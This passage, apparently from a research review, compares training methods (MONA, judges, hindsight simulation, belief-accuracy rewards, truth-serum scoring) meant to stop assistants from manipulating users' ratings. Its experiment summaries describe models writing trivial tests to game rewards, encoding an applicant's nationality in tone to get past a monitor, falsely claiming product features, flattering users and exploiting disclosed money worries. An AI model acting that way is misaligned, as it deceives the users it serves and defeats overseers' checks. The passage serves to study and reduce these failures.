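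Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that customer-service assistants can use the same disclosure to help customers or to sell to them. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended in everyday decisions, then instructed the model to promote the other. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue. Twelve models used disclosed distress or money worries to push the option they were told to promote. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased how often they used a customer's disclosure this way by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it was not. GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern, and in one case it advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

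These assistants were following an operator's instruction, so the experiment didn't test training on ratings. It shows that many models can already exploit a disclosed weakness and that one uses such a disclosure to protect the customer, and hiding the disclosure would prevent both.

Personalisation can also lead a model to flatter users without being instructed to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of a particular invented person to elicit undeserved agreement. They ran each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person placed before it. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

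A profile of someone else had little effect on agreement. The length of the added text did not explain the effect, because a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced agreement. A long personal conversation raised agreement by about 2 points even when it came from a different person, so removing the profile but keeping the chat history would remove only part of the effect. The profile's effect shrank when 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversation separated it from the question.

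Besides human preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the written instructions that automated judges follow. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that they expected would lead a judge to favour flattering replies. Another model turned each value into grading instructions that didn't mention flattery, but the instructions for supportiveness still rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The researchers trained a small Llama model on these instructions and, for comparison, on instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the first set and 36.9 percent with the second, and was higher with the first set for each of the 20 values. Randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions, so the effect depends on how a value is spelled out.

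The three studies are separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference data and then study how it behaved when personalised, so they identify places where flattery can enter but do not show that it carries over from one to the next. The grading instructions matter for path-specific training because a developer who predicts ratings with a language model must tell it what a good reply is. Telling it that a good reply supports the particular user could bring back flattery that the objective was meant to exclude.

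Assistants may need to summarise user profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for correction. An assistant could then remember a user's allergy when planning dinner but ignore his need for reassurance when he asks whether his business plan is sound. The choice is hardest when the same trait can be used both to help the user and to exploit him. A history of gambling is a reason to answer a question about betting systems more carefully, but in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the assistant exploited notes about such a user.

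## Training methods that do without the counterfactual user

Most of the difficulties with path-specific objectives come from having to estimate how a user would rate a reply in a state of mind that the reply did not produce. Several other training methods avoid this estimate. We can treat each as a rough way to cut a causal path from reply to reward, and ask which conversational habits it would stop rewarding.

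### Rewarding one reply at a time

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. In a conversation, this means that training can favour a first reply because of the ratings it makes possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. (Farquhar was also the first author of the path-specific proposal.) The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The developer scores each action only for what it earns at once, and an overseer adds an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In situation s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

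r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a model fitted to human preferences or a hand-written rule, but the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper relies on the directed-path criterion of Everitt and colleagues. An agent trained in the ordinary way has an instrumental control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the current decision, so no directed path runs from that decision through later states to the agent's objective. The agent has an incentive only over the state it immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

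For an assistant, MONA cuts every path from a reply through later turns, so the assistant gains nothing by winning a user's trust in the first turn in order to exploit it in the third. But it also removes the credit for useful preparation. Meta's researchers found that users often do not react to a clarifying question, so under MONA the assistant would learn to ask one only if the overseer approved of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues show that good approval can make up for this loss. If the approval equals the reward expected if an expert took over after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

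The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in a two-step programming task. The model first wrote ten test cases for a problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same scoring, but the reward for the program no longer counted towards the test-writing step. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, which may have affected what it tried during training.

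An assistant could do something similar by talking a user into a smaller request and then fulfilling it. Suppose a man wants his whole lease checked. The assistant persuades him that only one clause matters, comments on that clause, and gets a high rating. MONA removes the later rating from the reward for the persuasion, though the first reply might still please him by making the job look easy.

### Where the incentive comes back

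In a second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

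The researchers then had a frozen model, one that training does not change, make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the new approval for the summary. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model reacted to it. Although training was still myopic, the new approval had restored the path from the summary through the decision to the reward.

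An obvious way to estimate a reply's long-term value, letting a simulated user continue the conversation and taking the rating at the end, would again reward the assistant for shaping the later turns, this time by influencing the simulated user.

Even with well-designed approval, MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence its current rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve flattery in individual replies, and that an agent could still gain by convincing a human rater that its action will turn out well. If the rater is the user, most of the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found would remain.

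| Setting | Turns | Source of the reward for the harmful reply | Effect of rewarding each reply separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | The user's rating of that reply | None |
| Political questions | 1 | The user's rating of that reply | None |
| Booking help | 2 | Mostly the user's rating of that reply, since he cannot see the error | Probably small |
| Action advice | 2 | Partly later ratings, which rise if the user goes ahead | Removes that part |

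MONA matters more in longer conversations, but there is little evidence about these because Williams and colleagues found training over ten turns unstable in their experiments. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over many turns improve.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The natural step for an assistant is a single reply. But the models that out-argued expert debaters sent nearly 300 words at once, and few overseers would check every claim in a reply that long.

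The method also offers no guarantee against harm that builds up over several turns, since an early step may earn approval for its own sake. Warm replies might earn approval in every turn, and the trust they create would make later flattery more effective, even though training never rewarded the combination. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought those systems posed limited risks. They also expected MONA to reduce performance, because the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer does not understand.

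### A judge in place of the user

If the problem is the assistant's incentive to influence the user's current rating, the developer can get the rating from a different judge, such as a paid rater, an expert or another language model. This replaces the path from the reply to the rating through the user's state of mind with one through the judge. By the theorem on directed paths, the assistant may have an incentive to influence the judge instead.

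The new path is usually less dangerous because an assistant normally has little information about the judge to exploit. A judge can also see records that the user cannot, such as the error from the booking tool, and may not share the user's mistakes. For example, a pharmacist would give a poor rating to a reply that agreed with the woman who wanted to stop her blood-pressure tablets, so the developer would not have to work out what she would have thought after a default reply.

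However, the pharmacist cannot tell whether the warning addressed the side effects that bothered the user, so a developer may want to combine both ratings. Suppose the user rates agreement 0.9 and the warning 0.5, as before, while the pharmacist rates them 0.1 and 0.8. The warning then has the higher combined score if the user's rating has less than about 64 percent of the weight. This limit is lower for users who want agreement more strongly, so a single weight for everybody will be wrong for some groups.

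Judges can also reward flattery, as paid raters sometimes do. A developer could reduce this by removing the user's opinion from the question before the judge sees it, but the judge would then sometimes not know why the user was asking.

Freezing a judge model keeps the assistant from changing it during training, but the assistant can still learn its weaknesses. This happened in the loan experiment and with the filter that Williams and colleagues tried, which let the assistant talk users out of their trips. The researchers expect both paid raters and language-model judges to be vulnerable to such tricks, since both have limited information and make mistakes. The user also reads the reply the judge favored, so a subtly misleading reply is likely to mislead both.

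Decoupled approval, which Uesato et al. proposed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), collects feedback on a different action from the one the agent took, so the agent gains nothing from an action that interferes with the feedback. The method might suit an assistant that can change a rater's files or calendar. It helps less with conversation, because a rater has to read a reply to rate it, and the reply can persuade them as they read. The paper's comparisons include agents that are also trained myopically but get feedback on the action they took, which shows whether decoupling adds anything to myopic training.

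### Showing raters the outcome

People may also rate a bad reply highly because they cannot foresee its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given right after a conversation depends on a prediction of those consequences, and that the reply can distort this prediction. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and what results. The rater sees this simulated outcome before rating the reply.

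They compare two values. Let z be the user's state of mind after the reply, s the state of the world (for example, which features a television has), and U(s, z) the benefit to a user in state z who acts in world s.

- The foresight value is the average of U(s, z) over the worlds that the user considers possible after reading the reply.
- The hindsight value is the average of U(s, z) over the worlds that the simulator considers possible.

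Both values depend on z, because a user's beliefs affect what he buys. In the foresight value, z also determines which worlds enter the average, so a reply can raise the value by making the user too optimistic. The simulator's choice of worlds does not depend on the conversation, so the assistant cannot influence it. Liang and colleagues conclude that errors in the simulator give the assistant no incentive to distort predictions. But these errors can still mislead training. For example, if the simulator overrates one brand of television, training will favour steering users towards that brand.

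In causal terms, hindsight rating cuts the path from the reply to the rating that runs through the user's expectations, and keeps the path through the user's decision and its result. It therefore evaluates the result but not how the assistant brought it about. A lie that frightened a user into buying the right television would score as well as honest advice. A path-specific objective that held the user's beliefs at their default would give the lie no credit for the purchase.

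In the main experiment, a shopping task, a chatbot saw a table of features for three products, and the user, who could not see the table, wanted a particular feature such as 8K resolution. The benefit to the user was 0 if he bought nothing, −1 if the product he bought lacked the feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price he paid. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user and gave the ratings. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. After training on ratings that took the simulated outcome into account, the chatbot correctly reported that none of the products had it.

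They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who asked about products by choosing from fixed options and read replies generated in advance. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the item they had bought met their requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
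|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so thumbs-up ratings collected then could not have distinguished the two. This is some of the best evidence from real people that immediate ratings can hide serious harm. But people only tested the finished chatbots, and a model produced the ratings used in training.

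The study also shows a gap in the method, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. A user whom a booking assistant has talked out of a trip is in the same position. Hindsight feedback would penalize a false confirmation, because the simulated user would discover that he had no ticket. It would not penalize talking him out of the trip unless the simulation also showed him what he had missed.

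The simulation also has to extend far enough into the future. In the action-advice setting, users who did something harmful had a good experience, and showing raters only that experience would increase the reward for nudging. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple form of simulation may not be enough for situations with several stages.

Flattery often leads to no outcome that would expose it, as when a person who is told that his poem is wonderful never finds out otherwise. On a general test of flattery, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings in the shopping task raised the score to 0.700, and training with hindsight lowered it slightly, to 0.667.

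### Whether to show outcomes at all

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object to hindsight feedback. They list six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Simulated outcomes are fourth and fifth, and recreating ordinary reinforcement learning is last. They expect the second approach will often be the right one. In it, an overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. They would deal with flattery separately, through better oversight of individual replies.

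The results of Liang and colleagues show a weakness in this position. If the overseer is the user, a misleading reply distorts the prediction that MONA relies on. On the other hand, the loan experiment shows that an agent can learn to produce good outcomes by means its designers would reject. Liang and colleagues want to improve present-day chatbots, while MONA is meant for future systems whose strategies people may not understand.

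Whether showing raters a simulated outcome closes the path through the user's state of mind seems to depend on the outcome. An assistant cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution by influencing what the user believes. But if the simulated outcome is that a user feels content with a more extreme political view, the assistant may have produced that contentment, and showing it to the rater would reopen the path. A cautious developer could show raters outcomes that someone can check independently of the user, such as whether a ticket exists, and leave out how the user came to feel.

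### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Some methods reward or penalize the behaviour itself. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by how far a listener's beliefs move from the truth during a conversation. They list the relevant facts in advance and have a language model report the listener's belief about each one. The measure, which they call belief misalignment, is

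(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of the speaker's messages

In an invented example, a house has a garden but no garage. The buyer starts out 50 percent sure that it has each, so his distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The seller sends two messages. If they tell him the truth about both features, the distance falls to 0 and the misalignment is −0.5. If they mention only the garden, the misalignment is −0.25. If they claim that the house has both, it is 0. Lower is better, so leaving out the missing garage scores worse than telling the whole truth, even though every statement is true.

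Abdulhai and colleagues tested their measure, belief misalignment, on simulated conversations about house viewings, nutrition, charity donations and bargaining. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.58 to 0.74 with four other measures.

The researchers then used the measure as a reward in the house-viewing task, where a model playing the seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit. The instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a misalignment of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most successful version, trained with reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce misalignment, scored 0.11, which is 77.6 percent lower. Its task score fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though the researchers do not consider this a significant sacrifice, and scores varied widely between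 conversations. Supervised training on filtered conversations reduced misalignment only to 0.25 but kept the task score at 0.52, which some developers might prefer.

This method keeps the path through the listener's beliefs but rewards only changes that make those beliefs more accurate. It needs no default reply, because it compares the listener's beliefs with those he held before the conversation. It does need a list of the facts that matter. For a house viewing, the list has five features, but it would be hard to draw up for a question like the one about the knee supplement. Flattery that involves no listed fact would go unpenalized.

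The 77.6 percent reduction was also measured with the same metric used as the reward, and a language model estimated the listener's beliefs. A model trained over many turns might learn to score well with the simulated listener without informing a real one, much as the loan model got past its monitor. Human ratings of the trained model's conversations would be a better test.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

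Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reduce flattery without user ratings, judges or correct answers. They adapt the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule designed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. For each question, the model generates 64 replies. Each reply contains an answer, true or false, and a prediction of how often people would answer "true", which stands in for a prediction about the other replies. Part of the reward depends on the answer:

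log(actual share of replies with this answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions in the 64 replies. If 60 percent of replies answer "false" and the predicted share was 45 percent, each of those replies scores log(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29. An answer that is less common than predicted scores below zero. The other part of the reward is for accurate predictions.

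An answer that follows the user's stated opinion is easy to predict, so it should receive little reward. If all 64 replies agree with the user and predict this with full confidence, they all receive zero. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group, flattering answers have a lower expected reward than honest ones. The proof treats each reply as a rational participant with its own evidence and assumes that their predictions are already well calibrated. It does not show that training will make the model flatter less.

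They tested this on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with 1,000 true/false questions, each with a user's opinion. On the 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent.

The result is less convincing for other models. In the same test, three of the four other small models showed no significant improvement, though one of them had initially changed only 10 percent of its answers. The fourth, Phi-3, improved significantly with only one of the two prompts. The researchers had also hand-picked the version of Phi-3 they tested, because later training made it give the same answer whatever the user said. In a second test, where users pushed back over five turns, all five models held their positions longer on average, and the improvement was significant for three.

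It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced flattery almost as much as the full reward did, and the researchers say their analysis cannot explain this. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer in both conditions, with about the same accuracy as guessing.

A developer who has correct answers can do better with supervised training. Training on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer reduced the share of changed answers to 1 percent, using about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is meant for cases where nobody has labelled the answers, but it rewards the answers the model itself tends toward, so it may strengthen a mistake that most of the replies share.

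Leaving user ratings out of the reward removes the path through the user's state of mind. This method also discourages the assistant from agreeing with views the user already held, a behavior that a path-specific objective can leave in place. But it needs answers that a program can count. It could train an assistant to answer "false" when a patient claims that stopping her tablets is safe, but not to explain the risk in a way she finds useful.

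### Training without ratings

An assistant can also learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) aim to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how far their actions can influence what happens later. They train a programming assistant on existing programs. They cut each program at a random point and use a language model to find the longest predictable stretch of the code that follows. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

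In a study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often. They also deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted.

An assistant trained to complete the predictable parts of a task and hand decisions back to the user gets no reward for pleasing anyone, because the training uses no ratings. It would be clearly better than an assistant that nudges people towards smoking. But Ellis and colleagues tested the training only on code, where the predictable parts are mostly routine. In a conversation, the predictable next step may itself be the mistake. If a woman has decided to stop taking her tablets, stopping is the predictable next step, and the assistant might simply help her do it.
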